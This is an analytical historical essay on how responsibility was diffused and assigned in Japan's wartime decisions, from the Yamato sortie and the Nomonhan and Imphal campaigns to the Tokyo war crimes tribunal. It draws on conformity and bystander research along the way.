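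The planners could have predicted this. The ships had no air cover, and American aircraft had sunk the Yamato's sister ship, the Musashi, the previous October. Yamamoto points out that the naval general staff had rejected a similar plan for Saipan in 1944. The staff had argued that the ship would probably not get there, and that even if she ran aground within range, her main guns would need working engines, hydraulics and electricity to fire. Those reasons applied equally to Okinawa. Takahashi, in *Fish Caught in a Casting Net*, cites a wartime diarist who doubted that the Yamato could achieve much. He describes the whole defence of Okinawa as a run of false reports, misjudgements and desperate hopes, made worse by distrust between the army and navy.

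After the war Vice Admiral Ozawa Jisaburō, who had been vice-chief of the naval general staff, said that, given the general air, he had thought the sortie natural and still did. Yamamoto cited this remark and wrote that those who called the operation reckless had detailed reasons, while its defenders had only the air. He also quoted Admiral Toyoda Soemu, the commander of the Combined Fleet, whose only answer to his critics was that he had had no alternative at the time.

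The record of who did what is much clearer than these remarks suggest. At the end of March the emperor heard the navy's plan for mass suicide air attacks and asked about the navy's ships. Oikawa, now the navy chief of staff, had declined to choose between war and peace in October 1941. He assured the emperor that the navy would use its whole strength. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Heaven Number One*, naval officers took the emperor's question as criticism. They may have been wrong, as Ryall's *Did Japan's WWII warship Yamato sail kamikaze mission over misinterpreted emperor question?* reports new evidence that an officer misinterpreted it.

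The navy first planned to use the Yamato as bait. The U.S. Naval Institute's *50 Years Ago Kamikaze Yamato* (1995) explains that she was to pretend to advance on Okinawa, draw American carrier aircraft away from the kamikazes, and then sail up the west coast of Kyushu to port at Sasebo. On the morning of 5 April, Toyoda announced that she would go to Okinawa after all, apparently because his operations officer, Captain Kami Shigenori, had urged it. Toyoda's chief of staff, Kusaka Ryūnosuke, was away in Kyushu and heard about the change by telephone. He complained that there was little point in asking his opinion once the commander had decided.

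Kusaka nevertheless flew to the fleet to persuade Vice Admiral Itō Seiichi, who had to lead the force and thought the mission futile and wasteful. Itō gave way when Kusaka told him that he was to set the nation an example of dying in battle. Yamamoto reads this as a professional recognising the kūki and ceasing to argue. But the admiral also had an order from his commander, and by Itō Yōichi's definition an explicit order is not kūki.

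The emperor's question fits the definition better. He had not told anyone to send the Yamato, but his officers inferred a wish from his words. If they misread him, they were responding to a pressure they had largely created themselves.

Toyoda was still responsible for the decision. He had authority over the fleet, he changed the plan, and he had superiors who could have held him accountable. He later wrote that he had put the chances at less than even and thought success would be a miracle, but felt that the navy had to use anything that could still fight. Ozawa had agreed when asked. In fuller versions of his remark about the air, he also says that he bore responsibility as vice-chief, but nobody acted on that. USSBS's *Japanese War Plans and Peace Moves* (1945) records that Toyoda became chief of the naval general staff in May, the month after the sinking.

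The ship's value to the navy changed between 1944 and 1945, which weakens Yamamoto's possible reply that only the mood can explain why the navy rejected one sortie and approved the other when the technical facts were the same. By April 1945 the navy had little fuel and few other uses for the ship. *Operation Ten-Go* (2020), on the history blog The Tides of History, cites a Rear Admiral Takata, who gave fuel and personnel as the reasons for the sortie. The mood probably made a bad plan harder to oppose, but identifiable men proposed, approved and ordered it, and some of them later cited the mood in their defence.

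### Groupthink and pluralistic ignorance

In the early 1970s the American psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink, in which a cohesive group suppresses its doubts to stay in agreement. Brady notes in *Groupthink* that its members may also come to feel righteous and invincible. Kūki does not require cohesion, and a person can feel it among rivals or strangers. Groupthink describes the Liaison Conference poorly, because its members distrusted one another and reported back to competing services. They did not feel invincible either, since Nagano would not promise them victory.

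Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately disagree with something but each thinks he is nearly alone. Suppose ten officials discuss a risky plan that three favour and seven think foolish. They would reject it in a secret ballot, but at the table only the three supporters speak. Each opponent takes the silence of the other six for agreement and concludes that he is outnumbered nine to one. All seven therefore say nothing, and the plan passes unopposed.

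A small change can reverse this result. Suppose two of the opponents will each speak after hearing one objection, a third after hearing two, a fourth after three, and so on up to the seventh, who needs six. Everyone stays silent unless someone objects unprompted. If one of the first two finds the courage to do so, the other follows, then the third, and soon all seven have objected, though nobody has changed his mind about the plan. This may be why pouring water sometimes works so suddenly. It also implies that pouring water will not work in a group that sincerely supports the plan.

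People who sense a strong kūki can also be right about what others think. In July 2012, sixteen months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Itō Yōichi surveyed 73 staff and students at his university in Akita. Some 97 percent sensed an air of opposition to nuclear power in Japan, and 85 percent wanted less of it or none themselves. The sample was small and unrepresentative.

In the autumn of 1941, Japan's army and navy were each waiting for the other to admit its doubts first, so their silence did not come simply from believing that nobody else had doubts.

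### Conformity in Japan and elsewhere

Yamamoto presented kūki as a Japanese trait, but Emura noticed that a Japanese translator had used the same word for Americans' reluctance to fight in another European war. Itō Yōichi thinks the cultural differences are mostly a matter of degree. Psychologists have tried to measure them with an experiment that Solomon Asch devised in the early 1950s.

Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In the experiment, each subject sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch, and answered second to last. On the critical trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8 percent of these trials. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered correctly,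 errors fell to about a quarter of that level.

Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled the later studies in 1996. In 44 strict replications, most of them with male American students, the average error rate was 25 percent. Across 133 studies in 17 countries, conformity was higher in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* notes that these cultural values mattered more than the size of the majority. That finding is about countries in general and does not establish whether Japan is among the more conformist ones.

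The psychologist Takano Yōtarō doubted the common view that the Japanese are more collectivist than Americans. In 1999 he and Osaka Eiko reviewed fifteen studies that compared the two, and judged that fourteen did not support it. Defenders of the view argued that the Japanese conform to their own group and not to strangers, so an experiment among strangers would miss the effect. Takano and Sogon Shunya therefore ran Asch's conformity experiment in 2008 with members of the same student clubs. According to *The power of social influence*, 40 male students, in groups with six to nine confederates, had an error rate of 25 percent, the same as the average for strict replications of Asch's experiment.

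Forty students are too few to rule out a modest difference, and other Japanese results vary. Mori and Arai used polarised glasses instead of confederates, so that one subject saw different lines from the rest. The 16 women conformed at about Asch's rate, but the 10 men did not conform at all. A study of 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina found a conformity rate of 35 percent. *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation* reports a 22-nation experiment on a more basic tendency, copying others' movements. It found little evidence that people in collectivist nations do this more readily.

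Takano also suggested that the common view might have arisen because Japan has several times united under threat from abroad, and observers attributed this unity to national character rather than to the threat. If he is right, explaining 1941 by a Japanese susceptibility to kūki is partly circular, because the war years are among the main reasons people believe in that susceptibility.

### Bystanders and diffused responsibility

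Conformity is about what people say in front of others. People can also feel less responsible for a task because others share it, even if no one disagrees and they cannot see the rest of the group. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this effect, called diffusion of responsibility, in 1968 with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. A recording made it seem that one participant was having a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

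The victim was not necessarily less likely to get help when more people were listening. If five listeners each have a 31 percent chance of helping, and act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, which is practically the same as with a single listener. Five people who feel less responsible can still be enough when any one of them can help alone. Feeling less responsible is more dangerous when the task requires several people to act together, or when somebody has to go first and take the blame, as a minister opposing war would have had to do.

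In another of their experiments, smoke came into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two confederates who ignored it. The students with confederates could see that the others were calm and probably took this as a sign that nothing was wrong, so this case is closer to pluralistic ignorance.

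Later reviews confirmed that bystanders inhibit helping. Latané and Steve Nida (1981) found that about 75 percent of people helped when alone and 53 percent when others were present. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found that bystanders reduced helping moderately, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these sooner. War with the United States was an obvious danger, so the bystander effect might have been weak in 1941.

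### From students to ministers

Students who conformed in Asch's line experiment gave up a correct answer to avoid a moment's awkwardness in a short session. The ministers had months to consider a policy with no obviously correct answer, and the armed services behind them could bring down the government. The ministers also remembered that young officers had murdered statesmen in 1936. They may have kept silent out of calculation or fear, which the line experiment does not measure. Students at a modern university are also a doubtful guide to admirals born in the 1880s.

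The experiments are more useful for showing that historians do not need a special Japanese psychology to explain why some doubters kept quiet. Ordinary people in many countries will hide a clear judgement without any threat or order. From Asch's result with a partner, one would also expect Kaya and Tōgō to hold out longer on 1 November than either would have alone. They argued into the night, but both eventually gave way. Unlike Asch's confederates, the majority they faced could offer reasons and threaten a cabinet crisis.

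A 1975 field experiment by Thomas Moriarty bears more directly on divided authority. Moriarty staged thefts on a New York beach. When the victim had asked a neighbour to watch his things, 95 percent of the neighbours intervened, compared with 20 percent of those he had asked only for a light. Being asked to watch the things was enough to make a neighbour responsible, because anyone on the beach could stop a thief. Oikawa made a similar request when he left the choice between war and peace to Konoe, but Konoe had no power to stop the army.

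## Case studies of military failure

*Shippai no honshitsu* ("The Essence of Failure", 1984), the best-known Japanese study of the wartime forces, suggests that Japan's leaders avoided responsibility even within a single service with a clear chain of command, and therefore that divided authority was not the only cause. A general could give orders to the general below him, whereas Konoe had no such authority over the army.

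### Six defeats

Six scholars wrote the book, among them the historian Tobe Ryōichi and the management theorist Nonaka Ikujirō. They asked why Japan's forces had fought so badly, leaving aside why the country had gone to war with a stronger enemy. Working mainly from official histories and published memoirs, they reconstructed six battles and looked for what the battles had in common. They then compared the Japanese forces with the American ones.

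| Battle | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Nomonhan, 1939 | The Kwantung Army widened a border clash and lost to Soviet armour |
| Midway, 1942 | The navy tried to take an island and destroy the American fleet in one operation, and lost four carriers |
| Guadalcanal, 1942–43 | The army underestimated the Americans and sent troops in piecemeal |
| Imphal, 1944 | The army invaded India without the means to supply its troops |
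| Leyte, 1944 | The navy's strongest force turned back before reaching the American landing ships |
| Okinawa, 1945 | Tokyo wanted to hold the airfields, but the local army preferred a long defence inland |

In their book, Tobe, Nonaka and their colleagues found that commanders often had unclear aims, or two aims at once, as at Midway. Officers who had served together settled matters through personal ties, overriding the formal chain of command. The services judged officers more by their fighting spirit than by their results, and after a defeat they adjusted their methods without questioning the assumptions behind them. The book's main conclusion, quoted in *継続された失敗* (Tsujimoto 2018), is that the forces adapted so completely to one model of strategy that they could not unlearn it and lost the ability to renew themselves.

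Tobe later found the same faults in the war in China. *日本の戦争指導* (2007) broadly accepts the criticisms of Horiba Kazuo, who wrote a history of how Japan directed that war. The government took more than a year to settle on war aims, and field commanders acted without waiting for the army's leaders in Tokyo. Tobe adds that poor direction did not bring immediate defeat against a weaker opponent, though it would against the United States and Britain.

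### Nomonhan, 1939

The border between Manchukuo and Mongolia, a Soviet ally, was unclear in many places, and most of its markers had broken or vanished. The Kwantung Army clashed with Soviet and Mongolian troops more than thirty times in the first months of 1939. Tsuji Masanobu, a major in the operations section of the army's headquarters, wrote the rules for handling these clashes, which required the army to crush any border violation at the outset. He thought Tokyo's restraint in a border battle the year before had only encouraged the Soviets.

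Mitsui Hidetaka, in *ノモンハン事件から８５年* (2024), describes the discussions at headquarters after fighting broke out near Nomonhan. On 19 June the staff met to consider an offensive. Colonel Terada Masao, the senior staff officer, favoured one but wanted to wait because Japan was in a dispute with Britain over the British concession in Tianjin. Tsuji replied that waiting would invite a larger Soviet attack and that a victory would help the talks with Britain. Lieutenant Colonel Hattori Takushirō and another officer supported Tsuji, and Terada withdrew his objection.

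The chief of staff, Lieutenant General Isogai Rensuke, then said that an operation involving a whole division needed Tokyo's consent. Terada, who had urged delay shortly before, joined Hattori in arguing that Tokyo would probably refuse, so they should act without asking. Isogai suggested at least waiting for his deputy to return. They told him there was no time, and he gave way.

The staff also planned an air raid on the Soviet base at Tamsk, inside Mongolia. They knew that Tokyo opposed bombing across the border and kept their preparations secret. When Tokyo learned of the plan and sent an officer to stop it, the staff launched the raid before he arrived. They argued that it was a tactical measure to defend the border and was within the army commander's powers. The independence of supreme command had already freed the army from cabinet control, and a field army was now using a similar argument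 against the general staff.

The staff received warnings about the enemy. Colonel Isomura Takesuke of the headquarters' second section estimated that the Japanese faced two Soviet divisions, but the operations section answered that a third of the enemy's strength would be enough. Colonel Doi Akio, the military attaché in Moscow, had seen two mechanised divisions moving east on the Trans-Siberian Railway. After he told the commander and staff that this was no ordinary border dispute, Tsuji took him aside and warned him that angry young officers might kill him if he said so in Tokyo. In August a third specialist on the Soviet Union urged the army to gather its forces quickly. The commander, General Ueda Kenkichi, agreed with much of this, but his staff did not revise their plans.

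Japanese planners believed that a large force could not fight more than about 200 to 250 kilometres from a railway. The Soviets brought up far more men and supplies than the planners had thought possible, and in late August they broke the Japanese division at the front. About twenty thousand Japanese were killed or wounded in the whole campaign.

Afterwards the army retired Ueda and Isogai. It moved Hattori and Tsuji, who had attacked without permission, to other posts. By the summer of 1941, however, Hattori headed the operations section of the general staff in Tokyo, and Tsuji was working there too. The army was much harsher with some of the men who had done the fighting. Lieutenant Colonel Ioki Eiichi, who had pulled the survivors of his unit off a surrounded hill without orders, killed himself under pressure from his superiors.

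### How the Imphal plan passed its doubters

Arakawa Ken'ichi's *日本の戦争指導におけるビルマ戦線* (2002) describes how the army first considered invading India from Burma in the summer of 1942. Lieutenant General Iida Shōjirō, who commanded the Fifteenth Army in Burma, thought the plan absurd. Rather than refuse, he had his staff draw up an even bolder version, hoping to frighten his superiors into dropping the idea. Mutaguchi Renya, one of his division commanders, told him that supply problems made it unworkable. Tokyo postponed the plan indefinitely but did not cancel it.

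Mutaguchi changed his mind in early 1943, when a British brigade under Orde Wingate crossed the mountains and the Chindwin River into Burma, which he had believed no large force could do. He concluded that he could not defend Burma from behind the river and should attack first, but he overlooked that aircraft had supplied Wingate's men. In March he took over the Fifteenth Army from Iida. He had commanded the regiment involved in the skirmish near Beijing in July 1937, and he came to feel that, having started the war, he ought to win it by invading India.

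Mutaguchi wanted his men to carry what food and ammunition they could over roadless mountains, take the British base at Imphal and live on its supplies. His chief of staff, Obata Nobuyoshi, opposed the invasion and asked another general to talk Mutaguchi out of it. Mutaguchi removed Obata, who had been in the post for little more than two months.

Three headquarters stood above Mutaguchi: the Burma Area Army under Kawabe Masakazu, the Southern Army in Singapore under Terauchi Hisaichi, and the general staff in Tokyo under Sugiyama. Any of the three commanders could have stopped him, but they were inclined to let him have his way, and the opposition came from their staff officers. Kawabe, who had also been Mutaguchi's superior near Beijing in 1937, heard the idea in April, called it magnificent and did not object.

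At a war game in Rangoon in June, Kawabe's chief of staff, Naka Eitarō, judged the plan too dangerous and offered a more cautious one. Inada Masazumi, the Southern Army's deputy chief of staff, agreed. He thought Mutaguchi was relying on supplies he had not yet captured, and that the plan might have worked in the spring of 1942 but not against an enemy now preparing to attack. Inada told Tokyo he would not allow the operation unless Mutaguchi changed it.

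Tokyo nevertheless ordered preparations in August, and the instructions became vaguer as they passed down the chain of command. The Southern Army asked its subordinates to consider what to do if the British did not attack, in which case Japan would have no need to strike first. Kawabe's headquarters did not pursue this question, and its own order did not clearly require Mutaguchi to change his plan. Mutaguchi presented it unaltered at another war game later that month, and Naka, who was there, did not object. Colonel Katakura Tadashi, a senior member of Kawabe's staff, told Naka that his silence had given the Area Army's approval, and asked how they could now make Mutaguchi revise anything.

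In September Inada again demanded changes to the Imphal plan, but this time Naka defended it. Katakura urged Kawabe to treat Mutaguchi's refusal to amend the plan as disobedience. Kawabe declined because he did not want to interfere in a subordinate's planning. On 15 October the army suddenly transferred Inada to another theatre. That month it also brought back Hattori, whom it had removed after Guadalcanal, to head the operations section in Tokyo. Inada had held that job in 1939, when the section was trying to contain the fighting at Nomonhan. Arakawa suspects that Hattori let the Imphal plan through because it might help an offensive he was preparing in China.

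Inada's successor, Ayabe Kitsuju, attended a final war game in December, to which Mutaguchi had not invited the division commanders who would have to carry out the plan. Ayabe approved the plan, obtained Terauchi's consent and took it to Tokyo. Sanada Jōichirō, the head of the operations division, objected, but Ayabe was his senior and had held the same post before him, and Sugiyama persuaded Sanada to agree. Tokyo authorised the plan on 7 January 1944, using a type of directive that the general staff could report to the emperor afterwards instead of seeking his sanction first.

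Mutaguchi devised the Imphal plan, and Kawabe, Terauchi and Sugiyama all had the authority to reject it. Because responsibility is easy to assign, Imphal does not fit the strong version of Maruyama's theory, in which nobody decides. But a staff officer who wanted changes could expect the next headquarters to insist on them, and each approval made the plan harder to object to.

### The meeting of 6 June

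The advance began on 8 March, and Mutaguchi directed it for six weeks from a hill town about 300 kilometres behind the front. The British commander, William Slim, had learned the outline of the plan by February and chose to fight on the plain around Imphal, where he could supply his troops. When Mutaguchi moved forward in late April, he told a visiting staff officer that his men were just short of the strength they needed. He also wrote to Naka that he was deeply ashamed when he thought of Tokyo. Arakawa infers that Mutaguchi already knew he had failed.

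On 25 May Satō Kōtoku, who commanded the division at Kohima, north of Imphal, sent word that he would withdraw by 1 June to find food. Mutaguchi could not stop him and covered up the retreat by ordering Satō's men to march to Ukhrul, collect supplies and be ready to attack Imphal by 10 June. Ukhrul was some 200 kilometres away by road, so they could not have arrived in time.

Kawabe visited Mutaguchi on 6 June. Mutaguchi later wrote that the words "it is time to give up the Imphal operation" had risen to his throat but that he could not say them. He had wanted Kawabe to read them in his face. Kawabe wrote in his diary for that day that Mutaguchi seemed to have something more to say but could not say it, and that he left without pressing the matter.

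There is better evidence that Mutaguchi kept silent about halting the operation than that Kawabe wanted to halt it, although historians often say that both men wanted to stop when they met. The diary entry confirms that Kawabe noticed the silence and chose not to ask about it, but not that he had decided the operation should end. Mutaguchi wrote his account after the war, when it suited him to have favoured stopping. Kawabe could have ordered a halt without waiting for Mutaguchi to speak, and Mutaguchi could have recommended one and made Kawabe answer.

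The attacks continued the next morning, when a battalion near Bishenpur, south-west of Imphal, charged a British observation post. Three officers leading its companies died in the assault. One of them, Second Lieutenant Abe Toshio, had spent a month behind British lines that spring, destroyed a major bridge and brought all 28 of his men back alive.

The British reopened the road between Kohima and Imphal in June, and the Japanese could no longer claim to have Imphal surrounded. Mutaguchi and Kawabe then recommended what amounted to a halt. On 1 July the high command told the emperor that ending the operation would have very little effect on Burma as a whole, and within two days the Southern Army ordered the halt.

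JACAR gives Japanese losses of more than 30,000 killed and over 20,000 dead of illness and starvation, though other common estimates put all Japanese deaths nearer 30,000. Arakawa calculated that two of the three divisions lost 13,376 dead, about 7,500 of them from June onwards. An order to retreat on 6 June would have spared those who died in four more weeks of attacks and let the rest start back sooner. Many of the 7,500 would still have died retreating hungry through the monsoon.

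### When doubt costs more than failure

During the campaign, Mutaguchi dismissed all three of his division commanders, none of whom had agreed with his plan. Satō wanted a court martial to explain why he had retreated, but the army had doctors declare him mentally unfit and avoided a trial that would have examined his superiors' conduct. The army put Mutaguchi on the reserve list, then recalled him in January 1945 to run a school for officer cadets. It promoted Kawabe to full general that March.

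A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how such treatment affects the review of a plan. Suppose a general thinks a plan has a 30 percent chance of success. If he approves it, he gains 10 points of credit if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. If he blocks it, his superiors think him timid and he loses 3 points. Approving the plan gains him 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so he approves it even though he expects it to fail.

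If superiors stop punishing doubt, a reviewing officer loses nothing by blocking the plan, but he still does better by passing it. He will block it only if he would also lose more than about 4.3 points should it fail, because a 70% chance of losing 4.3 points roughly cancels the 3 points he hopes to gain. If he still loses 3 points for expressing doubt, the penalty for failure has to exceed about 8.6 points. Adding reviewers does not help if they all face the same rewards, which may be why four levels of command made so little difference to the Imphal plan.

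Penalties for failure and dissent were inconsistent. Failure ended the careers of the commanders Ueda and Isogai, but did much less harm to the staff officers who had pushed them. Katakura criticised the Imphal plan more bluntly than anyone and does not seem to have suffered for it, while Obata clearly lost his post for objecting. Inada may also have been moved for objecting, but the only evidence is the timing, and the army may have had other reasons. Arakawa adds that the army generally preferred bold plans to cautious ones, and thinks this helped Mutaguchi win promotion.

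Kikuzawa Kenshū, an economist of organisations, explains such failures without assuming that the officers were foolish or unable to learn. In *軍事組織の不条理とその解決*, he points out that the army had invested in bayonet charges and the navy in decisive fleet battles since the war with Russia. Anyone who wanted to change course had to persuade people whose careers depended on the old methods. If persuading them takes too much effort, it can be rational to keep using a method that everyone knows is inefficient. This describes Kawabe's staff in September 1943 fairly well. They knew what was wrong with the plan, but changing it meant a confrontation with Mutaguchi that their commander did not want.

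### Six failures and no successes

Tobe, Nonaka and their colleagues studied six Japanese defeats and no victories, so they could identify what the defeats had in common but not whether the victories shared it. If 80 percent of all Japanese operations had unclear aims, and this made no difference to the result, six defeats picked at random would all have unclear aims about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A feature found in all six cases may therefore just have been common in the Japanese forces, whether they won or lost.

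The victories of 1942 are a serious problem for explanations that blame Japan's military failures on its officers' risk-taking. Tsuji helped plan the Malayan campaign, and Mutaguchi commanded a division at the capture of Singapore and in the conquest of Burma. The army in Malaya also moved fast with light supplies and lived partly on captured British stores. These officers won in 1942 while taking risks similar to those they took in the failed campaigns.

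The book's conclusion offers an answer to this, because if the forces were too well adapted to one kind of war, their habits should have worked until the enemy changed. Imphal fits this explanation. Slim had retrained and re-equipped his army, while Mutaguchi still expected British and Indian troops to run when he surrounded them, as they had at Singapore. But to explain both victory and defeat, the book needs a way to predict when a habit will stop working, and it cannot derive one from six defeats.

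Nonaka and his colleagues later studied successes. Nonaka wrote a book on the US Marine Corps. According to a reader's notes on his 2022 retrospective, the Corps kept changing because people kept questioning whether it should exist. In 2005 the original team published a volume on how losing sides in other countries' wars had recovered. These books supply some of the missing comparisons, but they don't cover the Japanese victories.

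Allied failures belong in the comparison too. A British offensive on the Burmese coast failed in early 1943, and Arakawa describes Wingate's expedition that year as having heavy losses and no strategic purpose, though it raised British morale. In *日本的集団浅慮の研究*, Abe Kōtarō compared Japanese army and company failures with the American decisions from which Janis developed the theory of groupthink, and found some of them surprisingly alike.

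Mitsui applied Janis's theory of groupthink to Nomonhan and found all the conditions and symptoms it lists, though he concedes that a single case cannot settle the matter. Finding that every item applies is not very informative. His evidence that the headquarters was cohesive includes Tsuji's claim that he had never known a headquarters so united, but Terada, Isogai and Isomura all disagreed with Tsuji before they gave way or he ignored them.

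### What the officers remembered

Much of the dialogue in these accounts comes from men who were defending themselves. Tsuji wrote a book about Nomonhan. Hattori, who had planned many of the war's operations, wrote a standard history of it. Terada later said that he should have staked his job on his objection, and Hattori said that he should have respected Isogai's cool judgement. Such regrets are believable because they reflect poorly on the speakers, but they also make the disaster look like a lapse in one or two meetings.

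Ichinose Toshiya's review of a 2024 book by Tsunoda Ryō on the army officers' association describes a split between older members who had risen to high posts and younger members who blamed the older men's policies for the deaths of so many of their classmates. Friedman sorts officers' explanations of the defeat into two groups, one that emphasised Japanese culture and another, writing from 1960 onwards, that emphasised strategy and operations. Officers who blamed culture did not have to identify the commanders who had made mistakes.

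Mutaguchi became more confident as he grew older. In 1962 a former British staff officer, Barker, wrote to him praising his April 1944 order to push on from Kohima to the railway at Dimapur, an order Kawabe had cancelled. Mutaguchi called the letter a message from God, declared that he would have won, and blamed Kawabe. Arakawa checked this claim against the British and Japanese official histories. A British brigade stood on the road to Dimapur by 4 April, and the Japanese battalion best placed to advance failed in a night attack and lost its commander. The Japanese division also had little food and was still waiting for its artillery. Arakawa concludes that the advance would have been extremely difficult.

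He also clears Yanagida Motozō, one of the dismissed division commanders, whom critics had accused of losing his nerve and letting an Indian division escape. The two battalions blocking its retreat were nearly destroyed before Yanagida told them to open the road. Mutaguchi had left them without reinforcements by splitting Yanagida's division between two routes.

Research since 1984 has also revised the account of Nomonhan. Russian figures published after the fall of the Soviet Union put Soviet casualties at well over twenty thousand, at least as many as the Japanese. The Kwantung Army still lost the ground it had fought for, but the battle was less one-sided than Japanese readers had long believed.

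## How courts and inquiries allocated responsibility after the war

After Nomonhan and Imphal, the army had punished some officers and promoted others without working out who had decided what. The Allied judges in Tokyo had to determine each defendant's responsibility, because a criminal court convicts or acquits individuals. Of the twenty-eight men indicted, twenty-five were still on trial when the judges gave their verdicts in November 1948, and the judges convicted them all. They sentenced seven to death, sixteen to life imprisonment, Tōgō to twenty years and another former foreign minister, Shigemitsu Mamoru, to seven years.

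### How the prosecutors chose the defendants

*What Are Class A War Criminals?*, a chapter on the politics of the trial, lists the prosecutors' four criteria for choosing defendants. They needed firm evidence against a man, grounds for charging him with "crimes against peace" (planning, starting or waging aggressive war), and signs that he had joined the conspiracy or at least not opposed it. He also had to represent an event or an organisation. Most of the prosecutors knew little about Japanese politics, and few people abroad could name a Japanese leader other than Tōjō, so it was efficient to pick men who had held high posts at the time of each incident.

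This method produced a defendant for each office, but not always the man who had done the most. On 8 April 1946 the prosecutors dropped Ishiwara but kept Itagaki, although the two had planned the Manchurian railway explosion together. They added Shigemitsu and General Umezu Yoshijirō only because the Soviet prosecutor, who had arrived late, proposed them. The court never passed judgment on Konoe, the premier in September 1941, or on Sugiyama and Nagano, the chiefs of staff who had pressed him for a deadline. Konoe and Sugiyama killed themselves in 1945, and Nagano died of illness during the trial.

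### One plan from 1928 to 1945

Conspiracy is a convenient charge to bring against a divided government because it makes the agreement itself the crime. To convict a minister of starting a war, a prosecutor would normally have to prove what the minister decided and what difference it made. If the ministers all deferred to one another, the prosecutor might fail against every one of them. *United States et al. v. Araki et al.* (1948), the judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, held that a conspiracy arises when two or more people agree to wage aggressive war. Anyone who later adopts its purpose and helps prepare for war also becomes a conspirator, even if he drops out before the end.

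But a conspiracy still requires a group with a common purpose that lasts as members come and go. If several ministries merely moved toward the same policies without agreeing to do so, there was no conspiracy for anyone to join. The prosecutors dated this conspiracy from January 1928 to the surrender, a period in which Japan had more than fifteen cabinets.

The majority of the judges traced the conspiracy to a group outside the cabinets. Their account began with Ōkawa Shūmei, the writer they had excused from trial as mentally unfit. Before 1928 he publicly urged Japan to expand in Asia, by force if necessary, and predicted a war between East and West. By the time General Tanaka Giichi was premier, from 1927 to 1929, a party of officers and civilians was promoting Ōkawa's programme against ministers who preferred to expand peacefully. The judges dated the conspiracy from then. In their account,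 its members used propaganda, assassination and unauthorised military action to overcome their opponents and take control of the government, and attacked one country after another as opportunities arose.

The judges thus knew about the quarrels that Maruyama described, but they saw them as a fight that one side won. They also found too little evidence of a plan to divide the world with Germany and Italy, and considered only ten of the fifty-five counts when reaching verdicts on individuals. They cleared two defendants of conspiracy, Shigemitsu and General Matsui Iwane, whose troops had captured Nanjing in 1937.

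The judges' main evidence of a lasting purpose was that the conspirators' later declarations did not differ materially from Ōkawa's. But many Japanese officers and politicians wanted an empire, and they could have shared that ambition without agreeing to pursue it together. The judges also treated men as members of the conspiracy if they went along with the policy. They found that Shimada did nothing beyond the duties of a naval officer until he became navy minister in October 1941. In their view, he then joined the conspiracy, which was already more than twelve years old, by taking part in decisions over about seven weeks.

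The judges could have held the men in office in 1941 responsible without finding a conspiracy dating from the 1920s. They separately convicted eighteen defendants of waging aggressive war against the United States, and in several cases relied largely on what the defendant had done in office in autumn 1941. They noted that Suzuki Teiichi regularly attended the Liaison Conference, "the virtual policy making body for Japan", and that Tōgō "concurred in all decisions adopted". The conference records support both findings, whether or not the conspiracy existed.

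### "A Cabinet member may resign"

The judges' rules on prisoners of war dealt most directly with officials' claims that a matter was outside their jurisdiction. The judges placed the duty to protect prisoners on the people who made up the government, and refused to treat the government as "a political abstraction". They wrote that "a Cabinet member may resign" if he knew soldiers were mistreating prisoners and was powerless to stop them. If he stayed, he accepted responsibility for later mistreatment, even if his own ministry had nothing to do with prisoners.

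The judges at the Tokyo trial did not expect officials below the cabinet to resign. They cleared Mutō over the massacres at Nanjing because, as a staff officer under Matsui, he could not have stopped them. But they convicted him over atrocities in the Philippines, where he could influence policy as chief of staff.

Hirota suffered most from the judges' view of a minister's duties. As foreign minister, he had received reports of the killings at Nanjing, raised them with the War Ministry and accepted its assurances that the killings would stop. The reports continued for at least a month. The judges held that he should have insisted on action in cabinet and that his failure to do so was criminal negligence. By the normal practice of Japanese ministries, he had acted correctly in referring the matter to the ministry responsible.

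The judges reasoned similarly about Tōgō and the decision for war. He pleaded that he had joined Tōjō's cabinet to make the talks with Washington succeed, and that resigning once they had failed would have been cowardly. The judges pointed out that he did resign in September 1942, over the treatment of occupied countries, and doubted his sincerity.

A minister who resigns to avoid personal guilt may only remove an obstacle to war. When Konoe resigned in October 1941, he left the choice between war and peace to Tōjō. But the case that Tōgō should have resigned is strong, because the army staff feared in November that his resignation would bring in a cabinet that avoided war.

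### Why seven men received death sentences

The sentences are a poor guide to whom the judges held most responsible for the war.

| Defendant | Waging war on the United States | Atrocities | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tōjō | Guilty | Guilty | Death |
| Shimada | Guilty | Not guilty | Life |
| Kaya | Guilty | Not guilty | Life |
| Suzuki Teiichi | Guilty | Not guilty | Life |
| Kido | Guilty | Not guilty | Life |
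| Tōgō | Guilty | Not guilty | 20 years |
| Hirota | Not guilty | Guilty | Death |
| Matsui | Not guilty | Guilty | Death |

According to *What Are Class A War Criminals?*, Britain and the United States had decided long before the trial that death sentences should be based on atrocities. Many people thought crimes against peace had been outlawed only after the event, and hanging anyone for them seemed dangerous. In June 1948 the American judge, Myron Cramer, told the president of the court, Sir William Webb of Australia, that no international statute prescribed death for planning or waging aggressive war. All seven men sentenced to death had been convicted of atrocities. Three others with such convictions, Hata, Koiso and Shigemitsu, went to prison.

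The prison terms proved short. Satō Kenryō, the last of these prisoners, was paroled in March 1956. By then Shigemitsu had been foreign minister again for more than a year, and Kaya became minister of justice in 1963.

### The judges who disagreed

Seven of the eleven judges wrote the judgment and excluded the other four from the drafting. The seven agreed with the Nuremberg court that aggressive war had already been a crime. Henri Bernard, the French judge, complained in his dissent that the eleven had never met to discuss the findings of fact. The court did not allow the separate opinions to be read aloud.

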